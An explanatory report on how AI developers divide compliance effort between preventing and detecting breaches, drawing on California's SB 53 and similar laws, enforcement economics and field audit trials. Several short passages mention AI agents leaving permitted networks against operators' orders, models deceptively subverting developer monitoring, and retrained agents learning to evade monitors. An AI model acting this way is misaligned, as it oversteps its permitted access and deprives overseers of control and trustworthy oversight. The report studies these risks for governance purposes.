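# Preventing and detecting compliance breaches inside AI developers

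## What a compliance programme at an AI developer has to do

AI developers are subject to laws on advanced AI, their own published safety policies, and internal rules on who may train, test and use a model. A compliance programme is the people, rules and procedures a company uses to try to meet these obligations. Banks and drug makers have run such programmes for decades, but AI developers are newer to the work. California's law on the safety of the most capable models, the first of its kind in a US state, took effect only in January 2026.

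A compliance breach is an act or omission by a company, its staff or its AI agents that breaks a law, a published commitment or an internal rule. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Prevention consists of training, advice, technical controls and required approvals, which act before a breach occurs. Detection consists of monitoring, audits, staff reports and investigations, which find a breach once it has begun or ended. A team with limited staff cannot do both thoroughly, so somebody has to decide how to divide compliance officers' time between helping product teams before a launch and searching for breaches after it.

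### One launch from design to release

A hypothetical developer with a compliance team of five gives itself twelve weeks to build and release a coding agent that will write and run software for customers. In week 2, the product team decides which systems the agent may access. Training ends in week 6. In week 8, the company's own engineers start using the agent for their daily work. This is called internal deployment, and it often comes before public release. In its safety framework, the published policy on which risks it tests for and which safeguards it will apply, the company has promised to test the model's hacking ability before anyone uses it widely, inside or outside the company. The testers are running late and have tentatively scheduled that test for week 10.

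From week 8 the company is breaking its own published promise, because engineers are using a model that nobody has tested for hacking. In week 9 an engineer in a hurry gives the agent the password to a database that an internal rule puts off limits.

A compliance officer who sat with the product team from week 2 would probably have caught the late test, because it was in the schedule. She could then have moved the test forward or held back internal use. She would not have caught the password, because nobody planned it. An officer who spent the same weeks reading access logs might have found the password in week 11, two weeks after the breach began. This delay between the start of a breach and the company learning of it is called the detection lag. She might also have found the late test through the logs, but too late to prevent engineers from using an untested model from week 8 until the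 test in week 10.

Five people working 46 weeks a year supply 230 person-weeks. If the company has thirty launches a year and a thorough review takes six person-weeks, reviews use 180 and leave 50 for everything else. Halving the time spent on each review would free another 90 person-weeks for searching for breaches. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many breaches a person-week of review prevents, how many a person-week of searching finds, and how much harm a breach does before anyone notices it. Software that reads logs could change the answer by reducing the staff time that searching takes. Detection can also prevent breaches through deterrence, because staff who expect the company to find out may never break the rule.

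### Where the obligations come from, and who can breach them

A law binds the company whether or not the company agreed to it. For instance, a developer in California has fifteen days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. A safety framework binds the company because the company made its promises publicly, as with the hacking test. An internal rule, such as the one about the database, is the company's own, and management can usually change it quickly without telling anyone outside.

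Under California's SB 53, a large developer's published promises about managing catastrophic risk, which once put only its reputation at stake, are now legal duties. The developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing that risk, according to the text reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. If it fails to comply with its own framework, it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Some internal rules may also become legally binding, because the framework must describe the internal governance practices the developer uses to put it into effect.

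SB 53 applies to few companies. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

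Who commits a breach matters as much as where the rule comes from. The company commits a breach when management makes the decision, for example when executives release a model knowing that a promised test has not been done. An employee commits one by exceeding her authority, for example by copying a model's weights (its trained numerical parameters) to a private laptop. An AI agent commits one by doing something its operator forbade, such as leaving a test network it was told to stay inside and connecting to a third party's server. Agents did reach outside systems in 2026, and a later section covers those incidents and the California lawsuit against OpenAI.

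SB 53 places duties on developers, not AI agents. An agent's conduct matters under the law mainly when the developer has to report it. One of the four kinds of critical safety incident is a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

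Which tools a compliance team should use depends largely on whether the breach would come from an employee, an AI agent or management. Data-handling courses and the threat of dismissal have no effect on an agent, but blocked network routes and activity logs work on both agents and employees. Breaches by management are harder to prevent and detect, because executives can overrule controls and the people best placed to report them work for them.

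### The tools in order of timing

A compliance programme first trains staff in the rules before they have a decision to make, usually when they join and in a yearly course. It also gives advice on particular projects. An engineer might ask whether a dataset is allowed, or a compliance officer might join the design meetings and raise the hacking test herself. Technical controls then make some breaches difficult or impossible, whatever anyone intends. For example, a permission system can block the agent from getting the database password, and software can require two people to approve any export of weights.

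Pre-deployment review is a check that a model or feature must pass before the company releases it or uses it internally. The reviewer reads the test results, compares them with the framework and the law, and approves the launch, refuses it or sets conditions. The review is useful because the company can still change its plans. But the pressure to launch is highest at this point, and the review covers only what the project team has disclosed or the reviewer thinks to ask about.

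Once people or agents are at work, monitoring begins: a person or software examines records of their activity for signs of a breach. In automated monitoring, software, now often an AI model, reads these records and flags suspicious cases for a person to check. A less obvious drawback is the staff time spent on false alarms, which grows with the false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that the software wrongly flags.

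Reporting channels rely on people who already know about a problem. SB 53 requires large developers to let staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents report anonymously, to update the person who reported each month on the investigation, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the developer does not have to share it with that person.

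An audit checks whether the controls worked as the company claims over a past period. The auditor might pick ten of last year's launches and ask for the signed review of each one. An investigation starts from a suspicion raised by an alert, a staff report or an audit finding, and establishes who did what and when. It ends a particular breach and often shows which control failed, so the company uses the results to improve its training and advice.

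Whether a tool prevents or detects a breach depends on the breach as well as the timing. Suppose the reviewer in the invented launch opens the file in week 9. She can still prevent the release of an untested model, but she has also detected that engineers have been using it since week 8. This overlap is common at AI developers because much use happens inside the company before release. A review that covers only the public launch comes too late to prevent breaches in that internal use.

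### The three lines model

Large companies commonly divide compliance work using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors has promoted. Operating teams are the first line, risk and compliance staff are the second, and internal audit is the third.

At an AI developer, the operating teams are the researchers, engineers and product managers who build, test and ship models. They are responsible for the risks their work creates. They take the compliance training, build and run the technical controls, and assemble the evidence for pre-deployment review. They also do much of the everyday monitoring, because they own the logs.

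Risk and compliance staff write the rules, provide training and advice, and review launches. They also follow up monitoring alerts, run the reporting channel and carry out most investigations. They use nearly all the tools for both prevention and detection, so the choice between the two is mainly about how they spend their time.

Internal audit is an in-house function, independent of management, that checks the controls and reports to the board. Its work is almost entirely detection. It examines the compliance staff as well as the engineers, and it is the natural choice to investigate a suspected senior manager or the compliance team itself. An outside auditor is separate from the engineers, the compliance staff and internal audit.

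The model exists partly because people are poor judges of their own advice. A compliance officer who recommended a design and later approved it has little reason to look for evidence that she was wrong. In a team of five, though, the same person may well both give the advice and check it, and separating the two roles would take more staff than the company has. A later section covers proposals to set up internal audit at AI developers.

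### What current rules require

As of October 2026, only part of the relevant law is in force. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Under the amendment, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The duties on frameworks and audits begin on 1 January 2028 under the text of the act (Illinois General Assembly). Most of the rest takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

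The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI describes steps a developer can take to comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance by other adequate means. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff of AI developers, says that the signatories' duties apply from August 2025 and that enforcement by the European Commission begins in August 2026.

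The US Sentencing Guidelines, which are older, reward compliance programmes rather than require them. When a court sentences an organisation for a federal felony or a serious misdemeanour, an effective programme counts in the organisation's favour. To qualify, the organisation must "exercise due diligence to prevent and detect criminal conduct", according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Effective Compliance and Ethics Program* (2010). Missing one offence does not by itself disqualify a programme, as VictimLaw's *18 U.S.C. app. § 8B2.1* (2018) states. The Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) still pairs prevention with detection and describes the aim as self-policing. The guidelines would not apply to a late safety test that breaks SB 53, because that leads to a civil penalty under state law. They matter here because their criteria are widely accepted outside the courts, which the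 Commission's *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022) calls the most significant achievement of the guidelines' chapter on organisations. The Commission is judging its own work there, and wide acceptance does not show that the programmes reduce crime.

| Rule | In effect | Before the event | After the event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; publish a transparency report by the time of release; send the state regular summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; run an anonymous reporting channel | AGORA |
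| RAISE Act (New York) | 1 January 2027 | As in California, with a more detailed framework; file a disclosure statement with the state | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | New York State Senate |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 | As in California; file a disclosure statement with the state | Report as in New York; run an anonymous reporting channel; hire an independent auditor every year | Illinois General Assembly; WSGR Data Advisor |
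| EU Code of Practice | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Evaluate models, with outside evaluators for most new ones; set and meet a security goal; under Commitment 8 (responsibility for systemic risk), resource risk teams and keep them independent | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; analyse root causes; maintain channels for concerns | Kodama and Chen |
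| US Sentencing Guidelines | 1991; section on compliance programmes 2004 | Due diligence to prevent crime | Due diligence to detect crime | U.S. Sentencing Commission; U.S. Sentencing Commission |

The state laws require less of developers before anything goes wrong than it may appear. A developer must write down its thresholds and safeguards, publish them and keep to them, but no state official approves a model before release. The developer also chooses how much to promise, which gives it an incentive to promise little, because it can be fined for falling short of the monitoring it promises. New York's requirement to describe the approach "in detail" may weaken that incentive somewhat.

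The reporting deadlines also leave a gap, because they don't limit how long a developer takes to detect an incident. California's fifteen days run from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A developer that takes six months to notice an incident and one day to report it has met the deadline, and one that never looks for incidents may never trigger a deadline. The framework must describe how the company identifies incidents, but the laws set no minimum effort for finding them.

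Most breaches would not reach the authorities anyway. Under all three state laws, unauthorised access to model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The engineer's shared password would not qualify, and neither would a theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone, unless it met one of the other definitions. The EU Code is stricter. According to Kodama and Chen, it requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the removal of weights, within five days.

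Legislators have disagreed most over outside audits. An earlier version of the California bill included yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 53* analysis, but the enacted law omits them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York also dropped audits, along with whistleblower protections. Illinois kept audits, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from transparency to verification.

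The Illinois auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Under the enacted text, the audit covers only the section on frameworks and transparency reports, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering the Act's obligations generally. Incident reporting is in a separate section, so the auditor would notice a missed incident mainly as a failure to follow the framework. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before the duty begins, which seems sensible because few people have audited a company of this kind.

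None of these texts specifies how to balance prevention and detection. The state laws require some of each and leave the amounts to the developer's own framework. The EU Code, as Kodama and Chen summarise it, calls for appropriate resources for risk management but does not divide them between the two. The Sentencing Guidelines include both aims without weighting them. As these rules are worded, the invented company could assign four of its five compliance staff to either launch reviews or reading logs and still comply, provided that it kept the commitments in its own framework.

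## What economic theory says about acting before or after a breach

Since the 1960s, economists have studied how much a state should spend on preventing harmful acts and how much on catching the people who commit them. The compliance team's staffing problem is closely related. Most of the economists' models concern polluters, drivers and burglars. The models need some changes to fit a company that polices its own staff, but they show what the best balance between prevention and detection depends on.

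### How detection prevents breaches

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) treats offenders as ordinary decision-makers, who break a rule if they expect to benefit more from doing so than from spending the time on something else. Suppose an engineer gains the equivalent of $20,000 by skipping a safety test, because her bonus depends on the launch date, and dismissal would cost her $100,000. Suppose also that she neither likes nor dislikes risk. If she thinks the company has a one in ten chance of finding out, the expected penalty is $10,000 and she skips the test. If she thinks the chance is three in ten, the expected penalty is $30,000 and she runs the test. In this example, the company prevents a breach just by getting better at detection.

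In this calculation, a higher chance of punishment and a harsher punishment are interchangeable. Catching offenders is expensive, while a fine moves money from one person to another. So if offenders are neutral about risk, the cheapest policy for a state is to catch very few and punish them severely. Becker noted that people with judicial experience thought the chance of conviction mattered more than the severity of the sentence. In his framework, that would mean offenders like taking risks.

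An employer can't rely on rare checks and very large penalties, because dismissal is usually the worst it can do. If the penalty can't exceed $100,000, the company needs at least a one in five chance of catching the engineer for the expected penalty to match her $20,000 gain. Deterrence inside a company therefore depends mostly on the chance of getting caught.

Becker wanted to minimise the sum of the harm from offences, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them, rather than to eliminate offences. Better technology reduces the cost of catching people, and his examples from the 1960s included wiretapping and "computer control". On this reasoning, a company that gets cheap software for reading logs should do more detection than before.

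Such software also catches many kinds of breach at once, as a police officer on the beat does. *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* contrasts this general enforcement with effort aimed at a single type of offence. When all enforcement is general, the best penalties are low for minor acts and rise with the harm. If a company dismissed people for every breach its software found, someone who had already broken a minor rule would have little reason to keep the important ones.

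### Before the act, after the act or after the harm

The state can intervene at three stages, because the harm from a breach can come long after the breach itself. Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classified enforcement methods partly by their timing. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the argument in more detail. A state can prevent the act, for example by fencing a reservoir so that nobody can pollute it. It can penalise the act whether or not harm follows, for example by fining a hotel that has no sprinklers. Or it can act only after harm occurs, for example by making the hotel's owner pay after a fire.

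An AI developer has the same options. A permission system that keeps a coding agent away from a database works like the fence. Disciplining a manager who let engineers use an untested model penalizes the act, even if no harm has resulted. A customer's lawsuit over stolen data comes after the harm. Because a breach can occur before any harm does, finding it in time can still prevent the damage.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) named four factors that determine whether it is better to act before harm occurs or after: who knows more about the risk, whether the wrongdoer could pay for the harm, whether the wrongdoer might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run.

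An authority that knows less than the people it supervises should generally act later. If it doesn't know how likely people are to step on an exposed live wire, it can't set a sensible penalty for leaving the wire there, but it can penalise the injury. An authority that knows more should act earlier, unless it can simply tell people about the danger. In an AI company, the knowledge is split between the compliance officer, who knows what the safety framework commits the company to, and the engineers, who know which systems the agent can reach. Talking to colleagues is easy, so if engineers just don't know a rule, advice may achieve as much as a formal approval.

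The wrongdoer's ability to pay matters most when harm is rare and large. Shavell gives the example of an act that is worth 50 to the person who commits it and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty that applies only after harm must be at least 500 to deter the act, so it works only on people who have at least 500 to lose. If the act itself is always penalised, the penalty needs to be only 50. Few employees could pay for a serious AI accident, and some developers could not either, so it makes sense to penalise a missed test without waiting for an accident.

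California's SB 53 penalises developers that skip a test they promised in their framework, but the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer large enough to face it. If delaying a launch to run the test would cost more than that, the fine alone doesn't make waiting worthwhile, even for a developer certain that the state will find out. Losing customers' trust could matter more.

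If the authority probably won't catch the wrongdoer, penalties deter little and preventing the breach becomes the better choice. An employee who copies a model's weights and leaves the country may be beyond the reach of both the company and the courts, but blocking the copy doesn't depend on finding her.

Running costs can favour acting either before or after a breach. Fencing a reservoir is cheaper than posting guards around it, but putting a police officer in every car to prevent bad driving would be absurdly expensive. Shavell also observes that regulators tend to check fixed features, such as sprinklers, because they would have to watch a hotel continuously to know whether guests use barbecue grills safely. In the invented launch, the late hacking test resembles the sprinklers, while the shared password, like the grills, would require continuous watching. Automated monitoring matters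 in this framework mainly because it makes such watching cheaper.

Shavell described much of his discussion of existing law as conjecture. His four considerations are a good checklist, but he did not measure how much each one matters.

### Why a company may need both

Shavell also studied whether early and late action work better together. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), a firm spends *x* on care. More care lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. The ideal amount of care minimises *x + p(x)h*.

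A regulator who can't tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard suits the average firm, so safe firms spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little. A firm that faces only lawsuits takes account of its own risk, but not all of it, because it may not be sued or may not have enough money to pay for the full harm. It minimises *x + p(x)q* min(*h, y*), where *x* is its spending on care, *p(x)* is the chance of harm given that spending, *q* is the chance that someone sues, and min(*h, y*) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's wealth. A firm with wealth of 50, potential harm of 200 and an even chance of being sued therefore takes as much care as if the harm were only 25.

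Using both a standard and the threat of lawsuits generally works better than using either alone. The standard sets a floor, and the fear of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous firms above it, so the regulator can set the floor lower than it would without lawsuits. By the same logic, a company that is good at finding breaches could review routine launches less strictly. But if the threat of lawsuits is too weak to push any firm above the floor, the standard should stay as high as it would be on its own. A company should therefore know that its detection works before it relaxes its reviews.

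*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, working paper 1987, final version 1990) gives a different reason for using both liability and regulation. In its model, firms don't know how much care a court will demand. Extra care reduces both the expected damage and the chance that a court will find the firm careless. If the firm has almost no idea what standard the court will apply, a little more care barely changes that chance, so the firm takes too little. If it can predict the standard fairly precisely, a little more care reduces the chance substantially, and the firm may take too much. A rule set in advance can correct the shortfall in the first case.

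Kolstad and colleagues used genetic engineering, then a new technology, as their example of great uncertainty. AI is in a similar position. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so courts have had little time to decide what complying with a framework requires. Staff face the same uncertainty when an internal rule calls for "adequate" testing. A checklist of specific tests would help them more than a threat to punish whoever turns out to have tested too little.

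Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, criticized two arguments for combining regulation and lawsuits. In the model of Kolstad and colleagues, regulation alone could produce the ideal result, so the model doesn't explain why anyone would also use lawsuits. Schmitz also showed that Shavell's result depends on courts repeatedly making the same mistake. If only one injurer in four were sued, for example, a court could correct for this by multiplying damages by four. If courts make this correction and all firms are equally wealthy, combining the two methods never works better than using the more effective one alone.

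However, Schmitz found that combining a standard with liability for damages becomes useful again when firms' wealth varies. The standard then controls firms with little to lose, and the threat of damages controls the rest. Employees also differ in how much they have to lose. An engineer who has already accepted a job elsewhere has little to fear from dismissal, so the company needs technical controls to stop her. The prospect of getting caught may be enough to deter a colleague who would lose years of unvested shares. This seems a sounder reason for an AI developer to use both technical controls and penalties than a claim about courts' mistakes.

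### Why a company may choose not to look

In all these models the authority and the suspect are separate. A company that monitors its staff is both, because it may have to pay for what it finds. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) analyses this problem when the law holds a company responsible for every crime its employees commit. Monitoring saves the company money by deterring some crimes, but it also costs the company money by making the authorities more likely to learn about the rest.

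Suppose staff commit ten breaches a year, the authorities discover 10% of them, and each discovery costs the company 5, so the expected annual cost is 5. Monitoring reduces the breaches to six, but it also creates records and reports through which the authorities learn of half of the remaining breaches. The expected cost rises to 15, excluding the cost of the monitoring itself. A company that cared only about this cost would stop monitoring, even though monitoring prevented four breaches a year.

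The reporting deadlines in the new state laws, which run only from discovery, create a similar temptation.

Arlen and Reinier Kraakman developed the argument in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) by separating prevention measures from policing measures. Prevention measures make misconduct harder or less profitable, whether or not anyone would notice it. Policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, raise the chance that the wrongdoer is sanctioned. A company that is liable for every breach has good reason to spend on prevention, which reduces the number of breaches without exposing the remaining ones, but much weaker reasons to spend on policing.

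Policing also has a credibility problem. A company benefits from telling staff that it will investigate and report every breach, but once one happens, it may be better off keeping quiet. Staff who expect this will not take the threat seriously. A developer that divides its effort between prevention and detection according to its own financial interest is therefore likely to do too little detection, even if detection would do more good per person-week.

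The usual response is to reduce the penalty for companies that look for breaches, report them and cooperate. In the example above, the penalty per discovered breach would have to fall by two-thirds, from 5 to about 1.7, for monitoring to leave the company no worse off. The reduction would have to be larger still to cover the cost of the monitoring, so a small one would not change the company's decision.

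Lowering the penalty for people who report their own offenses need not weaken deterrence. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) considered a person who has a 20% chance of having to pay a fine of 100. If the authority lets offenders confess and pay 20 instead, the person's expected fine is unchanged, so they have no extra reason to offend. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to investigate people who confess. Early reports can also limit the harm, as with a toxic spill. The discount should be large when investigators have little evidence and small when they are about to identify the culprit anyway.

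Kaplow and Shavell suggested that employers could treat staff who admit misconduct more leniently than those they catch. An engineer who shared a database password would then have a reason to admit it the same afternoon, when changing the password might solve the problem. But people may still keep quiet because the leniency is too small, they underestimate the chance of getting caught, or they know that chance is low. Self-reporting also saves little when monitoring has to run anyway. Software that reads logs runs whether or not anyone confesses, so a developer that has it would gain mainly from shorter investigations and ending the breach sooner.

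### A simple model of the loss from a breach

The choice between stopping more breaches and finding them sooner can be put into one formula. Let *s* be the probability that the company stops a would-be breach before it starts. If the breach goes ahead, it does immediate harm *H* and further harm *r* per day until the company finds it on day *T*, so *T* is the detection lag. The expected loss per would-be breach is

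(1 − *s*)(*H* + *rT*).

Suppose the company stops 60% of would-be breaches and takes 30 days to find each of the rest, and each day a breach goes undetected adds one unit of harm. It could use extra staff time either to stop 80% of would-be breaches or to find the rest in 3 days instead of 30. These numbers are invented.

| Programme | Loss if *H* = 10 | Loss if *H* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Start: *s* = 0.6, *T* = 30 | 16 | 52 |
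| Stop more: *s* = 0.8, *T* = 30 | 8 | 26 |
| Find sooner: *s* = 0.6, *T* = 3 | 5.2 | 41.2 |
| Both: *s* = 0.8, *T* = 3 | 2.6 | 20.6 |
| Weaker review, faster detection: *s* = 0.5, *T* = 3 | 6.5 | 51.5 |

Finding breaches sooner is the better choice when the immediate harm, *H*, is 10, but stopping more of them is better when *H* is 100. This is because stopping more breaches halves the number that go ahead, which halves the loss however large *H* is. Finding breaches sooner removes only the harm that builds up between day 3 and day 30. That harm is 27 per breach, or 10.8 after multiplying by the 40% chance that the breach goes ahead, so the saving is the same in both columns. The two options are equally good when *H* is 24.

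The last row shows what happens if the company takes staff off reviews to speed up detection. If the share of breaches it stops (*s*) falls from 60% to 50%, the company still benefits greatly when *H* is 10. It gains almost nothing when *H* is 100, and any larger fall in *s* would then leave it worse off than at the start.

The formula also shows why irreversible harm favours prevention. Even if the company found every breach immediately, it would still lose (1 − *s*)*H*. With *H* at 100 and *s* at 0.6, that is 40, well above the 26 it could reach by stopping more breaches without speeding up detection. A company can cancel a leaked password within minutes, perhaps before anyone uses it, but it can't recall model weights from a stranger's server or undo a death. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, which studies activities whose potential victims can change their own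 exposure to risk, supports the same point in law. It shows that relying only on negligence lawsuits is inefficient when compensation can't make up for the whole loss, as with death or serious injury, and that the best policy may add safety rules set in advance.

This argument has a limit, because severe harm makes prevention valuable but not necessarily possible. A reviewer can raise *s* only for breaches that somebody foresees, so extra weeks of review don't help prevent a breach like the shared password, whatever the value of *H*. A technical control that blocks every export of weights avoids this problem, because its designer doesn't have to guess why someone might want to export them. But such a control also blocks legitimate work, and the formula doesn't account for that drawback.

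So far the model treats *s* and *T* as independent. Deterrence links them, because a company that reads its logs well finds breaches sooner and identifies more of the people responsible. Suppose that *s* = 0.5 + 0.5*c*, where *c* is the chance that a person who commits a breach faces a sanction. If *c* starts at 20%, *s* is 0.6, as before. If better monitoring cuts *T* to 3 and raises *c* to 50%, *s* rises to 0.75. With *H* at 100, the loss falls to 25.75, slightly below the loss of 26 when the company stops more breaches directly.

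Deterrence can therefore restore the case for detection even when the immediate harm is large, but only if the effect is strong. In this example, 40 of every 100 would-be breaches previously went ahead, and fear of a sanction has to prevent 15 of those 40. The next section turns to experiments for evidence on whether real monitoring deters anywhere near that many people.

### Where the assumptions are weakest

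The deterrence calculation assumes that people choose to commit breaches, but many breaches are accidents. An engineer who doesn't know that a database is off limits isn't weighing a gain against a penalty, so advice and a permission system work better for her than the threat of dismissal. Deterrence can still prevent some accidents. In Shavell's accident models, nobody intends the harm, but the prospect of paying for it makes people take more care. Similarly, an engineer who expects the company to check may look up the access rules before she shares a password. Deterrence is weakest when she doesn't suspect that a rule exists.

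Deterrence also depends on how likely people think they are to get caught. A monitoring system that staff don't know about can shorten the detection lag, but it can't deter anyone. If staff think the chance is 5% when it is really 50%, the company has paid for deterrence it isn't getting, and telling them about the monitoring may be the cheapest improvement. Too much detail, though, would show them which breaches the company can't see. Harsher monitoring may also lead a determined person to hide a breach, which lengthens *T*.

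Mistakes by the monitor weaken deterrence further. Kaplow and Shavell showed that false accusations do this as well as missed offenders, because they make obeying the rule less worthwhile. Suppose the company checks half its staff and the penalty is 100. With perfect checks, the expected penalty deters anyone who would gain less than 50 from breaking the rule. If the checks miss 20% of offenders and wrongly accuse 10% of the innocent, it deters only those who would gain less than 35. False alarms also take up staff time.

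An AI agent fits the theory worst, because the threat of dismissal doesn't work on it. The developer can retrain it or restrict its access, but the agent may not consider those consequences before it acts. Retraining may make later breaches rarer, or it may teach the agent to commit breaches the monitor misses. Becker's theory can't predict which, because it assumes a person whose interests are already known. The cautious assumption is that detection does not deter agents. Penalties can still influence the managers and engineers who decide what an agent may access and who monitors it.

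Without deterrence, the main benefit of detection is speed, which may matter more for agents than for people. An agent can take many more steps in a day than an engineer, so the harm may build up faster. If *r* is 10 instead of 1 and *H* is 10, the expected loss at the start is 124. Stopping 80% of breaches reduces it to 62, and finding the others in 3 days reduces it to 16. But if the agent does its worst damage in the first few minutes, that damage is part of *H*, and a monitor that raises the alarm on day 3 is too late to prevent it.

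## Controlled experiments on audits, inspections, controls and ethical reminders

In the last example, better monitoring had to deter 15 of every 40 people who would otherwise have broken a rule. Randomised trials are the best evidence on whether real monitoring deters close to that share. A lottery decides who faces the extra checks, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the checks rather than to differences between the people in them. The main trials studied village roads, factories, taxpayers and call centres, and none involved an AI developer.

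### Announced audits of village roads

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages in Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The money came from a national programme, and a typical grant of $8,800 more than doubled what the local government spent in a year. Elected village teams bought the materials and hired the workers, which gave them many chances to steal. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of these projects. Olken raised that to 100% for 283 villages, chosen at random, and told them so before they bought any materials.

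Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much material it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what the project had paid them. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with what the village claimed to have spent. Because some sand always blows off the truck, he also built four short test roads, with no theft, to find out how much material normally disappears.

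The share of road spending that went missing was 27.7% in the villages without extra audits and 19.2% in the audited villages. Across his estimates, Olken put the effect at about eight percentage points, a reduction of roughly 30%. For roads alone, the estimate drops to 4.8 points, which could be due to chance, when he compares villages only within the groups he used for the lottery. When he adds culverts and other side works, the effect is about nine points in every version of the analysis.

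The effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit rather than from the visits themselves. Auditors visited one village in each subdistrict during construction, to show they were serious, and visited the rest only after the engineers had finished measuring. Olken found no significant difference between the villages already visited and those still waiting.

A 30% reduction is close to the 37.5% needed in the earlier example. If fear of an audit stops 12 of the 40 would-be breaches, *s* rises from 0.6 to 0.72. With *H* at 100 and *T* at 3, the expected loss falls from 41.2 to 28.8, compared with 26 from stopping more breaches directly. So deterrence of the size Olken measured would close most of the gap between detection and prevention, even for a breach that does most of its harm at once. But he measured missing money, not the number of people who stole, and he got this effect by raising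 the chance of an audit from almost zero to 100%.

Almost 20% of the money still went missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. Olken attributes this to auditors rarely finding evidence that would convict anyone. They reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural. Half the villages had not kept the expenditure ledger properly, 38% had not followed the purchasing rules and 17% lacked receipts. The main sanction was the embarrassment of having the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimated that audits cut missing spending to about 6%. A company can likewise audit everything and still have only a small chance of sanctioning anyone.

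Villages that auditors scored higher on administrative paperwork had less money missing, by 5.5 points for each standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). The auditors' scores for the physical quality of the road did not predict missing money. An AI developer checking for breaches might sensibly start with launches that have incomplete review files.

Audits also shifted some of the misconduct into hiring. The auditors checked the accounts and the construction site but not who got the jobs, and in audited villages more of the jobs went to relatives of project officials. Olken acknowledges that this may have an innocent explanation, such as officials trusting relatives to work harder. Still, an AI developer that announced it was reading database logs should expect some people to start accessing the data in ways it doesn't log.

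Olken used a separate lottery to test something close to an anonymous reporting channel. Some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which the project team accounted for its spending, and some also received anonymous comment forms with a sealed drop box. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and the forms produced hundreds of comments per village, but neither measurably reduced missing spending overall. The forms did help where Olken's staff distributed them only through schools, which stopped village officials from directing them to their own supporters. The invitations reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and he suggests that people complained when they personally lost money. Few employees lose anything personally when a safety test is late, so a reporting channel alone may not reveal that sort of breach.

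### Inspections in California and Gujarat

California's workplace safety regulator chose some workplaces at random for inspection, which gave researchers a natural experiment. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told a congressional committee. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or the firms' survival.

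These inspections reduced mostly accidental harm, unlike Olken's audits, which reduced theft. An inspector can point out an unguarded machine and the owner can fix it the same day, which is closer to advice than to deterrence. The trial can't separate how much of the 9% reduction came from advice and how much came from fear of a penalty.

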